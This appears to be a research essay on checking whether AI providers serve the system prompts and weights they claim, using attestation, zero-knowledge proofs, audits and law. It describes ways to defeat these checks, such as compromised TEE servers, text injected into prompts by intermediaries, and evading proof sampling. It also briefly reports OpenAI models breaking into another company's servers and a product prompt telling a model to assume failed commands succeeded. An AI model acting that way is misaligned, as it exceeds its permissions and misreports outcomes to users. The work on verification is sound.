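Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise that its devices will send data only to servers that can prove they run publicly listed software. In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all the binaries (the compiled programs) and to give researchers access to live machines in a research mode. The announcement doesn't mention system prompts or weights, so it gives no reason to think that a reader could check either. Compiled programs are also hard to read. Husain and Nguyen (2026)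 say in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* that researchers who studied the software on Apple's devices reported that they couldn't match it to the published source through reproducible builds.

In the design described in Microsoft's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing*, customers encrypt their requests with a public key from a key service. The service gives the matching secret key only to machines whose measured software and settings appear in a public ledger. The settings include start-up commands and environment variables, so a prompt stored there would be measured. Microsoft doesn't list system prompts or weights among the things it measures, although Bicakci describes Microsoft's policy as listing approved versions of both.

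The first model in the service was Whisper, which turns speech into text and has little need for a system prompt. *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign* (Russinovich, 2026) still listed the Whisper service as a preview.

Microsoft also says it would restrict network and disk access for OpenAI models whose serving code is secret, to show that the program can't leak data even though nobody outside can read it. This is a sensible way to address privacy, but it doesn't show what instructions the program gives the model.

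*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, describes how to protect users' data, a model's weights, or both. Anthropic has not so far released a service that uses this design. Its attestation covers the programs, the operating system and the start-up process. The design treats the weights mainly as a secret that the model's owner wants to protect, so the owner checks the machine before releasing them to it. A user who wants to know which model is answering would need a way to check which weights the machine is running.

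OpenAI began an early test of its Private Inference feature with a small group of customers on 25 November 2026. *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the feature combines trusted execution environments (TEEs) with verifiable controls to isolate customers' data while the model runs. The article doesn't mention what OpenAI will measure.

| System | Status in late 2026 | System prompt | Weights |
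|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's Private Processing | In use | Logged and attested, but secret | Logged and attested, but secret |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | In use; Google Cloud version since June | Not mentioned in the 2026 announcement | Not mentioned in the 2026 announcement |
| Azure confidential inferencing | Preview, for Whisper | Not named among measured items | Not named among measured items |
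| Anthropic and Pattern Labs' design | Design only | Attestation covers programs, operating system and start-up | Released only to an attested machine |
| OpenAI's Private Inference | Early test | Unknown | Unknown |

Running a model with hardware attestation is somewhat slower. Microsoft's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing Preview* acknowledged an overhead that the company was working with NVIDIA to reduce. Bicakci expects the slowdown to depend on the workload, particularly memory use and input length, and advises agencies to measure it on their own systems.

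Faults are also harder for engineers to investigate, because Meta has disabled remote logins to these machines and filters what they can write to its ordinary logs. Meta has turned off a cache that would have let the model reuse work between requests, and the user's phone has to resend the conversation history each time.

### Which code runs and what the code does

Suppose the shop moves its prompt into the measured software but also adds a rule to the program that inserts "mention our premium range" when a question mentions a gift. The measurement covers this rule too. If the expected value is the hash of that program, attestation passes even though the published prompt is incomplete.

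Husain and Nguyen built a small simulation of this kind of problem, using the example of an Apple service that certifies photographs as genuine. Apple's cloud has to process the raw image to do this. They wrote one program that converted a photograph and returned it, and another that did the same but secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data derived from a reduced copy of the image. They put the hashes of both programs in the list of approved software.

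Both programs passed the same checks and returned identical files across 27 photographs. The researchers could reconstruct the reduced 64-by-64-pixel image almost perfectly from the data the second program kept. They found no evidence that Apple does anything like this, and they didn't test Apple's real system.

The result was largely predictable, since the researchers had approved both programs themselves. But the experiment shows that the app can only confirm that a program is on the list, and a person still has to read the program and decide whether it belongs there. Someone who read the second program would have had a good chance of spotting the extra step. They would also have a good chance of spotting the shop's rule about gifts, provided that the shop publishes the source code and other people can rebuild the measured program from it. Neither the automatic check nor reading the code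 shows whether the model obeys its prompt.

### Private inference goes wrong

Several smaller companies already sell AI services that run in TEEs, and events in November 2026 tested them. The security researcher HD Moore had planted fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers and detected people trying to use them. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company dropped three providers in response. It also removed 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution, from the list of those it considers safe for customers who want no data kept.

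Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that one of the three was apparently Phala, which sells only TEE-based services. The attackers got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE and reached a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Miller thinks the TEE would have stopped them if Phala had been using it properly. An open-source developer had reported similar problems at Phala before.

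The failure at another provider, NEAR AI, is more worrying for anyone who wants to verify a model, because the TEE was on. NEAR AI serves models with SGLang, the open-source program from the section on reproducible builds. SGLang has a function for replacing a model's weights while the server is running, and a flaw lets anyone who can reach that function run their own code. Miller found that NEAR AI had never set the password that should protect the function. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker exploited the missing password together with a bug in NEAR AI's own software that let outside requests through.

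NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the intruder could have watched requests on that server, including those in confidential mode. An intruder who can run code inside the machine could also change the prompt. The chip measured the software at launch, so the measurement would still show the approved software.

Even without the flaw, the function is a problem, because if a provider can replace the weights on a running server, a correct hash at launch doesn't prove which model answers an hour later. For attestation to prove this, the measured software must either lack such a function or check and report the new weights each time they are replaced.

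Before the attack, a company called teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had reviewed every version of NEAR AI's code since July. It pointed out the missing password in August but missed both the flaw that let the attacker run code and the bug that let the request in. According to Miller, the software that these providers use has had only one professional audit, in 2025, which covered a shared component. Volunteers have done the rest of the checking.

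In four reviews since March, including one of Miller's own, volunteers also missed a problem at Venice, a company that resells other providers' TEE-based services. Venice passes on encrypted questions, but the key for encrypting the answer travels outside the encrypted part, where Venice's server rewrites it. Someone who controls that server could substitute their own key and read the answers.

KTibow, the researcher who found it, also claimed that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction telling the model to repeat the whole conversation. If so, a company between the user and the model can add its own text to the prompt without changing the machine that attestation measures. A proper implementation would have the user's app encrypt and authenticate the entire conversation, so that the machine rejects anything added on the way.

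These cases involve a few small companies. Miller estimates that TEE-based providers handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so the sample can't show whether they are less secure than other providers. Their openness also helped outsiders trace NEAR AI's failure to particular lines in its public settings. By contrast, customers had only Anthropic's own account of its three bugs in 2025.

### Trusting the chip and its owner

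Even if the software has no flaws, users still have to trust the chip. According to Asad and colleagues, a user of AMD's technology has to trust that AMD put no back door in the chip, that the chip's security processor has no exploitable flaws, and that AMD keeps its root keys secret. On the first generation of these processors, researchers combined several flaws to extract the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys, which let them forge reports. With such a chip, the shop could run the "priciest" prompt and sign a report with the measurement for "cheapest".

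Apps can refuse chips with known flaws. Meta's app requires minimum firmware versions, and Meta publishes a log of certificates for the processors it uses, so an attacker who extracts the key from some other processor can't pass that processor off as one of Meta's. Apple keeps a similar ledger of the Google hardware in its system. It also requires evidence from at least two independent manufacturers for any component that an attacker could use to leak data, so one stolen signing key shouldn't be enough to fake that evidence.

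Physical attacks are harder to exclude. Asad and colleagues name three recent ones, BadRAM, Battering RAM and TEE.Fail, that target the connection between a processor and its memory. Some put a device on the connection to observe or alter data, and others make the processor treat one piece of memory as two. The attacks work on current TEE designs, though they require access to the machine and special equipment. AMD has since added a start-up check against the second kind of attack and includes the result in its signed reports.

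Chip makers don't promise to stop such attacks. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's design treats the software of the company running the server as untrusted, but assumes that the company won't tamper with the hardware. That assumption is reasonable for a hospital that rents a server from a large cloud company and worries about a dishonest administrator. It is less reasonable for checking a disclosure, because the company being checked may own the data center and have physical access to the hardware.

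An attack that only reads memory can undermine the disclosure as well as privacy, because the memory holds the secret key for the encrypted channel. A provider that could copy that key from a properly attested machine could let the machine pass the check, then answer the user from another machine with a different prompt. Because of the nonce, the provider would have to copy a new key for each connection, which makes the attack harder to run on millions of users but not on a few.

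How much protection attestation gives therefore depends on why the prompt might be wrong. If the measurement covers the prompt and the weights, and somebody has read the software, attestation should catch a forgotten update, an employee's unapproved edit or a cheaper model under the same name. A provider willing to attack its own servers could still defeat it. Renting the hardware from an independent company would make this harder, because the provider would then need that company's cooperation or a way into its data centre.

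## Can mathematical proofs replace trust in the hardware?

A zero-knowledge proof of inference is data that the provider sends with an answer to show that the answer follows from a particular model and input, without revealing the model's weights. Unlike attestation, it doesn't require trusting the chip. The check is mathematical, so a false proof fails even if the provider has tampered with the machine that produced it.

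### What the proof states

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the basic statement as

*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*),

where *y* is the answer, *F* is the model's calculation, *W* is the weights, *x* is the prompt and *r* is the seed for sampling, which the provider must not choose. The provider publishes a commitment to *W* in advance and then produces a proof for each answer. A verifier, who can be anyone, checks the proof against the commitment. The verifier doesn't need the weights, whereas TOPLOC and DiFR require the verifier to run the model.

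A verifier can check a calculation without repeating it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), and a small multiplication shows how such a check can work. Suppose the provider multiplies a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and claims that the product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number should be 50. The verifier picks two random numbers, say (1, 10), and multiplies the second matrix by them to get (65, 87). Multiplying the first matrix by that result gives (239, 543). The claimed product times (1, 10) gives (239, 553), which doesn't match, so the claim is false. For large matrices, this takes far less work than redoing the multiplication. The check works because the provider had to fix its claim before learning the random numbers.

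Proof systems apply more elaborate random checks to numbers that the provider has committed to, and they mask the few values they reveal. The provider's software usually derives the random choices by hashing everything in the proof so far, so no verifier has to be present and anyone can check the same proof.

Users still have to trust the hash function and the program that checks the proofs, but outsiders can examine both. The provider also has to agree to produce the proofs.

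### From thirteen minutes to nine seconds

In 2024, according to Song, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one graphics chip to prove that an answer came from a Llama model with 13 billion weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a much faster system, FlashProve, in November. Anthropic built it with researchers from several universities and companies to detect, for example, a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model.

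Solberg describes FlashProve running on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. FlashProve processes 24 passages of 1,024 tokens together at about 111 tokens a second, so a batch takes nearly four minutes, or about nine seconds per passage. Each proof is about 19 MB. According to Song, proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as ordinary prompt processing. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a similar range.

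By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most probable one after the passage. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply still passes if the provider cuts it short.

Solberg's own system, Sable, covers every token of a reply, the sampling, and the rule for when to stop. For a 4,096-token text from a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, Sable took 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, which is 41 to 50 times as long as computing the text and costs about six cents. But the proof is about 140 MB and isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that around 20,000 such proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable suits auditors of open-weight models.

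### Proving an integer copy

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers. Commercial models use floating-point numbers, and the rounding can depend on the order in which they are added. zkLLM, FlashProve and Sable therefore work with a copy of the model converted to integers or a similar format. In Sable, Solberg fixes how every step rounds, so the same input always gives the same output.

The copy is close to the original but not identical. On a standard test text, Sable's copy of the 32-billion-weight Qwen model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's copy of Llama 4 Maverick differed from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. The quality of the answers may still be similar. Sable's copies of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general-knowledge exam and a set of school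 maths problems.

A provider could serve the integer copy to its users so that the proof would cover exactly what they receive, but this would require new serving software. With one user, Solberg's version generated text slightly faster than a common 8-bit version of the model, but with 32 users it ran at 79% of that version's speed.

If the provider keeps serving the floating-point model, that model will sometimes give an answer that the integer copy wouldn't have given, and even an honest provider can't prove that answer. Song points out that these failures would also leak information. Whether a proof succeeds depends on hidden numbers inside the model, and an attacker could send many requests and watch for failures.

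### How FlashProve-Next works

Song's FlashProve-Next, also from November 2026, avoids the integer copy by checking random pieces of the floating-point calculation. Despite the name, it is the work of one independent researcher, not Anthropic. If the shop used it for its assistant, the process would go as follows:

1. The shop commits to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule, and publishes the result as one value, the model ID. A one-time proof shows that the commitment is well formed.
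2. The customer's software sends the question with a new random number, so the shop can't reuse an old answer and its proof.
3. The shop's servers answer as usual. Extra software records the numbers that go into and come out of each matrix multiplication.
4. After the answer is finished, the shop commits to these records with a Merkle tree.
5. A hash of the commitment, the question and the visible answer selects random pieces of the calculation and random tokens.
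6. For each selected piece, the shop proves that the recorded output is close enough to the correct result for the recorded inputs and the committed weights. For each selected token, it proves that the choice follows the committed sampling rule.
7. Anyone with the model ID, the question, the answer and the proof can check them on an ordinary processor.

Each check starts from the recorded inputs to the piece being checked, so rounding errors don't build up from one layer to the next and the allowed difference can stay small. The limits on this difference come from a public description of how accurately the hardware and software should calculate.

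Song tested these limits on about 3.8 million pieces of honest computation from five models and found no false rejections. But in an earlier test with the default settings of PyTorch, a popular program for running models, 2,268 of 3,024 honest results for two operations exceeded the limits, some by a factor of 31. A provider would have to change those settings, and doing so slowed a small model by 1% to 3%.

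### How many random checks are enough?

Suppose a provider falsifies a share *s* of the computation and the proof covers *k* random pieces. Each check misses the false pieces with probability 1 − *s*, so the provider escapes all of them with probability

(1 − *s*)ᵏ.

A provider will pass ten checks about once in a thousand tries if half the computation is false, and 35% of the time if a tenth is false.

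Ten checks are far too few, because the provider can try more than once. It can change one of its own random numbers, which gives a new hash and a new selection, and repeat this until the selection misses the false pieces. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ tries over the life of the service and wants the chance that any of them succeeds to be at most 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. After reserving half of that for other kinds of error, the condition is

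2⁶⁴ × (1 − *s*)ᵏ ≤ 2⁻⁴¹.

When *s* is one half, *k* has to be at least 105.

Song applies this to three separate pools: the computation that processes the input, the computation that generates the answer, and the choice of tokens. With a single pool, a provider could cheat when the document is long and the answer is short. If the document has 10,000 tokens and the answer has 500, generating the answer is about 5% of the computation, so a cheaper model could write the whole answer while about 95% of the pool remained genuine.

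| Threshold for each pool | Checks per pool | Total checks | Approximate proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (default) | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 205 | 615 | 1.95 times |
| 20% | 327 | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

At the default threshold, the proof guarantees that less than half of each pool is false. Song accepts that a provider could skip just under half of a pool's computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, on every answer without breaking that guarantee.

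The checks do offer some protection below the threshold, because a proof fails if even one selected piece is false. A provider that falsified 49% of a pool would pass all 105 checks only about twice in 10³¹ tries. At 10%, it would pass about once in 64,000 tries, which is easy to achieve because each try takes little more than a new random number and some hashing.

An outside party can limit the retries by supplying a random number after the provider has committed to its records. FlashProve-Next then needs only 51 checks per pool, or 153 in total, for a guarantee of about one in a million. The customer or auditor has to store the commitment before releasing the random number, or the provider could switch to a different commitment.

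Song defends the default threshold by arguing that the usual ways of saving money falsify nearly all of the computation. When Song replaced a small Qwen model with another, or rounded its weights to 4 bits, the whole computation counted as false. Using a cheaper model for 49% of the tokens would save less and require the provider to keep both models loaded.

Some shortcuts are harder to catch. In one test Song skipped every second layer and recorded zeros in place of the missing numbers. This saved 38% of the computation, but only about 0.01% of it looked false, because zero times any weight is correctly zero. Song then also counted a piece as false if any step leading up to it was false, and the figure rose to almost 99%.

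Two shortcuts remain possible:

- A model weighs every earlier token when it chooses the next one, and a provider can ignore those with very little influence. For documents of about 32,000 tokens, Song estimated that this could save up to 55% of the computation while staying within the rounding limits, or 37% if the provider also has to record one extra number. These are upper bounds, because Song's test already knew which tokens mattered least.
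- A provider could replace most of its work on the input with zeros above a certain layer. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of that work while only about 4% of the pieces count as false. It might ruin the answers, but nobody has measured that. Song leaves it out of scope because the extra checks would cost too much.

### What Song has run

The complete system has run only on small models. The times in the table include preparing the proof as well as producing it.

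| Model | Random checks | Time on one graphics card | Proof size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 315 | 3,878 seconds | 150 MB | 12 seconds |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 153 | 570 seconds | about 8 MB | 11 seconds |
| Qwen3-4B | 6 | 273 seconds | about 8 MB | 7 seconds |

The run with 315 checks used an 11-token hidden system prompt, a 15-token question, 116 tokens of hidden reasoning and a 10-token answer. The model took under four seconds to respond, and the proof took over an hour. The run with 153 checks used a newer version of the prover and a more powerful card, but the proof still took about 103 times as long as the response.

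Six checks on the larger model are enough to show that the software works, but too few to deter anyone from cheating. Four of the six test the computation, and a provider that falsified half of it would have a 1 in 16 chance of passing all four.

Song also tried 13 kinds of cheating on the 0.6-billion-weight model, including altered weights, skipped layers, a shortened conversation and a changed hidden prompt. Using 12 random checks, the verifier rejected all 13 and accepted the honest proof.

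Song proved one component of a 30-billion-weight model in 1.5 seconds. But that test made the relevant weights public and didn't tie the calculation to the answer the server sent, so it is weak evidence of how long a full proof would take.

Recording the numbers also slows the service. On the 4-billion-weight model, it reduced throughput by 1% to 13%. The loss was largest with long inputs and several users at once.

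Song hasn't completed the argument that the newer version reveals nothing about the weights, and that version's security rests partly on assumptions nobody has proved for this design. A computer has verified many of the theorems, but not that the software builds exactly the checks they describe. The newer version needs about 100 GB of memory for the smallest model.

Song suggests proving at most 1% of the answers, chosen after the provider has committed to all of them, so that the proofs cost about as much as serving the answers. This would probably catch a provider that cheated on hundreds of answers, but one that cheated on a single answer to one user would have a 99% chance of not having to prove that answer.

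### Which prompt did the provider commit to?

In FlashProve-Next, each proof shows that the hidden prompt was the one in the model ID. It doesn't reveal that prompt or compare it with a published one. The shop could publish "recommend the cheapest suitable product", commit to "recommend the priciest suitable product", and still produce a valid proof for every answer. In Song's cheating test, the changed prompt failed because it differed from the committed text, not from a published one.

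To connect the two, the shop has to open the part of the commitment that contains the prompt. Song's design makes this difficult because it hashes the prompt together with the secret key that controls sampling. In simplified form, that part of the commitment is

*C* = H(*r*, *K*, *p*),

where *r* is a random number, *K* is the sampling key and *p* is the hidden prompt. Anyone checking *C* directly would need all three. But the key has to stay secret, because someone who had it could predict the randomness in future answers and learn more about the model's internal numbers.

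The shop could instead make a separate commitment to the prompt, *c* = H(*r*′, *p*), and compute the model ID from *c* and the commitments to everything else. It would publish *p*, *r*′ and the other commitments. A reader could then recompute *c*, combine it with the other commitments and check whether the result matches the model ID, without learning the sampling key or the weights. Song doesn't include this step, but it would need only ordinary hashing.

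Anthropic could make separate cryptographic commitments to Claude's core prompt and its tool instructions, then open only the commitment to the core prompt, which it already publishes. With a single commitment to both, it would have to disclose all of the text or none of it, unless it produced another zero-knowledge proof about just the published part.

A valid proof would also limit unannounced changes. Song's design covers the templates that combine the prompt with other hidden text. If xAI had used such a system in July 2025, its servers could have produced valid proofs for answers influenced by the old instructions only if the commitment included those instructions.

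The provider can still publish a new model ID whenever it wants to change the instructions, and it could give each customer a different ID. Users would need a public log of model IDs to notice either practice. Changing a prompt doesn't require a new commitment to the weights, but Song's first version repeats the whole set-up proof each time. That proof took about an hour for the 0.6-billion-weight model, which would seriously inconvenience a company that had to correct a prompt quickly.

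### What the proof leaves out

A provider can prove that the model received a particular result from a search engine, but not that the result was true. It can also influence the choice of a few tokens after running the full computation, because the guarantee doesn't cover changes below the threshold.

The current version of FlashProve-Next also doesn't cover text from other models in the service, such as a classifier that screens questions or a model that summarises the main model's reasoning. Song says providers could cover these by giving each its own model ID. Until they do, a filter could replace or block an answer for reasons the proof doesn't show.

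The commitment also doesn't show what kind of model the weights produce. If a developer trained a hidden bias into them before publishing the model ID, every answer would still have a valid proof. The same would have been true of Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 if the company had included the steering vectors in its commitment at launch. Adding the vectors later would have changed the model ID, so users could have seen that something was different but not what.

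Like attestation, a proof also can't show whether the model obeyed its instructions.

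## What can auditors and the law establish?

An auditor with inside access can work with records the provider already has, while attestation and cryptographic proofs require the provider to build new systems. The auditor can also read secret instructions and judge whether they treat users fairly, which no proof can establish.

### What an auditor could check from inside

Suppose Anthropic let an auditor check the Claude Opus 5 prompt dated 9 November 2026. Four kinds of evidence would help, and outsiders normally see none of them:

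1. Deployment records list the prompt files that the servers loaded, with times. The auditor can hash each file and compare it with the published text.
2. Approval records name the person who wrote each change and the person who reviewed it. The employee who edited Grok's prompt at 3:15 a.m. in May 2025 would appear as an author without a reviewer, or the records would have a gap.
3. Routing rules determine which model answers and which users get a trial version.
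4. Logged requests, if the company keeps them in full, contain everything the model received.

The logged requests are the most useful because they include text that nobody recorded as a prompt change, such as the old instructions that reappeared in Grok's input in July 2025.

If the auditor reads 3,000 randomly chosen requests and finds no undisclosed text, the share of requests with such text is probably below 0.1%. But a sample that size would miss an intervention as rare as Fable 5's hidden limits about 41% of the time. The auditor would do better to group a whole day's requests by the hash of their fixed text and read one from each group. Even a prompt that the company used once in a million requests would form its own group. Steering vectors wouldn't appear in the requests, so the auditor would have to look for them in the serving software and its settings.

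The company controls all these records and could falsify them. To test for this, the auditor could open an ordinary account at home, ask about a child's ibuprofen dose in unusual wording, and later ask the company for the record of that request. The auditor could then run the recorded input through the model's weights, using a method like DiFR, to check whether the model would have produced the answer the auditor received. A falsified record would often fail this test if the hidden text had changed the answer. Using the auditor's own account also avoids reading other people's medical questions.

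Evaluators have only recently begun to work inside AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two cases. In March 2026, one person from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into another company's servers. The investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

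Auditors could probably compare a few dozen prompt files in six days, but not read all the code that can add text to them. A company can also change a prompt the day after a visit. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with public reports at least every quarter, and list unannounced visits as an option.

### Who got access in late 2026?

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, though the company can require some redactions.

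Redactions can limit how much of an audit readers can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it showed.

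This problem would affect a check of published prompts much less. An auditor could report that the published text matched in all 3,000 requests, or that it failed to match in 40, without revealing a trade secret.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which it announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their subjects are quite specific:

- Apollo Research is studying whether models covertly work against their developers. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months on this, looking at training, tests and OpenAI's internal use of its models.
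- METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results) and to test the company's monitoring.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for such things as deception and manipulation, for six weeks from early December.

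None of these announcements mentions comparing the prompts in use with published ones. OpenAI has not published a ChatGPT prompt to compare. At Anthropic, METR's staff might well have enough access to check the core prompt, but their announced purpose is to assess risks from advanced models.

Auditors' access also varies. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models and read selected tests, many past transcripts and safety documents. OpenAI decides on any further requests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators employee-level access.

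Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims that developers make. Evaluators could also test a developer's claim that the system prompt on its website is the one its servers use. This is unusually easy to check, though it is not the kind of claim Apollo had in mind.

### The dispute over what evaluators can publish

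An auditor who finds a false prompt also needs permission to publish the finding. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), which cites two unnamed people familiar with the private negotiations, both companies were seeking significant control over publication in those talks.

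The companies feared that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Another source told Reuters that information a company regards as a trade secret can also be relevant to a model's risks, which leads to arguments over redactions.

Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, according to Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October, a week before it announced METR's access. Anthropic replied that the description didn't fit all of its work. It said evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, while it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms that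 were still learning how its models work. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports and usually removed only secret details, and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts.

The agreements that followed are better than the positions Reuters described, though they still contain restrictions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an OpenAI engineer mentioned that someone had edited a prompt, Apollo would need a record of the edit or the company's confirmation before publishing that. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal.

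Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get its full, unredacted findings. Transluce isn't accepting payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part.

### An audit of 88 products' prompts

Checking that a published prompt is accurate leaves open whether its instructions are good for users. Lin and colleagues designed their July 2026 audit, AISPA, to answer that second question. People and a language model together marked individual instructions in the prompts as protective (+1) or problematic (−1). They sorted these instructions into eight subjects:

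- honesty about being an AI
- truthfulness
- privacy
- safe use of tools
- respect for the user's choices
- handling of unsafe requests
- prevention of harm
- fairness.

Every product except one had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 covered all eight subjects. The average number of protective instructions more than doubled between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic's products averaged the most, at 62.3, while some companies' products averaged fewer than five. Longer prompts have room for more instructions, so these counts partly reflect prompt length and are a poor measure of product safety.

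The problematic instructions are more informative. One prompt directed a model to work a user's personal information into its answers but never reveal that it had access to that information. Another told a model to "assume the terminal executed the command successfully and proceed" if it saw no output from a command. A user of that product could believe a backup had worked when it hadn't. Problematic and protective instructions often appeared in the same prompt, so someone who read only a published extract could get a much better impression than the whole prompt would give.

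Lin and colleagues describe the prompts as coming from real products. Since few companies publish theirs, the collection probably includes many extracted or leaked copies, which may contain mistakes or lack whole passages. A missing passage could make a product look better or worse than it is.

Lin and colleagues want companies to submit their prompts to independent auditors before release. The auditors would keep the text confidential and check it for manipulation, conflicts of interest, safety and fairness. A prompt that passed could get a public certificate, and a company whose prompt failed would get a report on what to fix.

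This would answer the best argument for secrecy, since rivals and attackers would never see the text. But a review before every change would delay urgent corrections, such as OpenAI's edit to reduce ChatGPT's flattery, so auditors would probably have to review some changes only afterwards. The shop could also get one prompt certified and use another.

### Tying an audit to secret code

Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, presented in October, proposes a way to close that gap. Hardware attestation can report the measurement of a secret program, but customers can't tell what the measurement means unless they trust the company's description of the program. Imamura's design replaces that description with two certificates, both produced inside a trusted execution environment. If the shop used it for the secret program that assembles its assistant's prompt, the process would work as follows:

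1. A public build program compiles the shop's secret source code. The chip signs a certificate with the hash of the source, the hash of the build settings and the measurement of the finished program.
2. A public audit program examines the same source code. The chip signs a second certificate with the same two hashes, the audit's settings and its verdict.
3. The shop runs the finished program on its server, and the server's chip reports a measurement in the usual way.
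4. The customer's app checks that the two certificates contain the same hashes, and that the measurement in the first certificate equals the one from the server.

In short, the certificates are

build: (*h*S, *h*C, *m*) and audit: (*h*S, *h*C, *settings*, *verdict*),

where *h*S and *h*C are the hashes of the source and the build settings, and *m* is the measurement. If they match, the customer knows that the running program came from code that received this verdict, and still hasn't seen a line of it. The customer does have to be able to inspect the build and audit programs, or the shop could write an auditor that approves everything.

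The secret material could be model weights or configuration files instead of source code, as Imamura mentions, and a system prompt would fit as well. A language model could audit the prompt, with public instructions to look for rules that favour the shop's own brand. The server would then have to include the prompt's hash in its attested evidence, or the shop could swap the prompt after the audit.

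The working prototype does far less. It runs Bandit, a program that looks for common security mistakes, on Python code inside an Intel processor. Bandit wouldn't flag a rule about premium products. The design also assumes that the audit tool is good, and an AI auditor could miss a cleverly worded instruction.

A company can also run many audits and show customers only the favourable ones. Imamura proposes that customers specify in advance which audit they require. For system prompts, a regulator or consumer group would probably have to specify the audit, since few users want to choose audit settings before asking a question.

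A human auditor could use a simpler version of this idea by signing a report that includes the hash of the prompt and the measurement of the program. Customers would have to trust the auditor's judgement, but the shop couldn't use the report to vouch for a different prompt on an attested server.

### What the law requires

Neumann and colleagues note that some governments require AI vendors to disclose system prompts for compliance. Under the main American rule, Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, federal agencies may buy only language models that meet two "unbiased AI" principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The second principle forbids developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can show that it is open about such judgements by disclosing its system prompt, or it can provide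 specifications, test results or other documents instead.

Under guidance the White House's budget office issued in December 2025, agencies normally ask vendors for basic documents, such as a usage policy and a description of the model, and can ask for more detail, including about system-level prompts, when they need it. Vendors give this information to the agency, not the public. False answers could be expensive, because a company that knowingly lies to get a federal payment can owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act, and an employee who exposes the fraud can receive a share of the money recovered. But the order doesn't set up any routine comparison between the disclosed prompt and the one on the vendor's servers.

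Ordinary consumer law covers more. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, including statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. Publishing the "cheapest" prompt while running the "priciest" one looks like a straightforward violation, and the Commission wouldn't have to prove that the shop meant to deceive anyone. No regulator seems to have brought such a case over a published system prompt yet.

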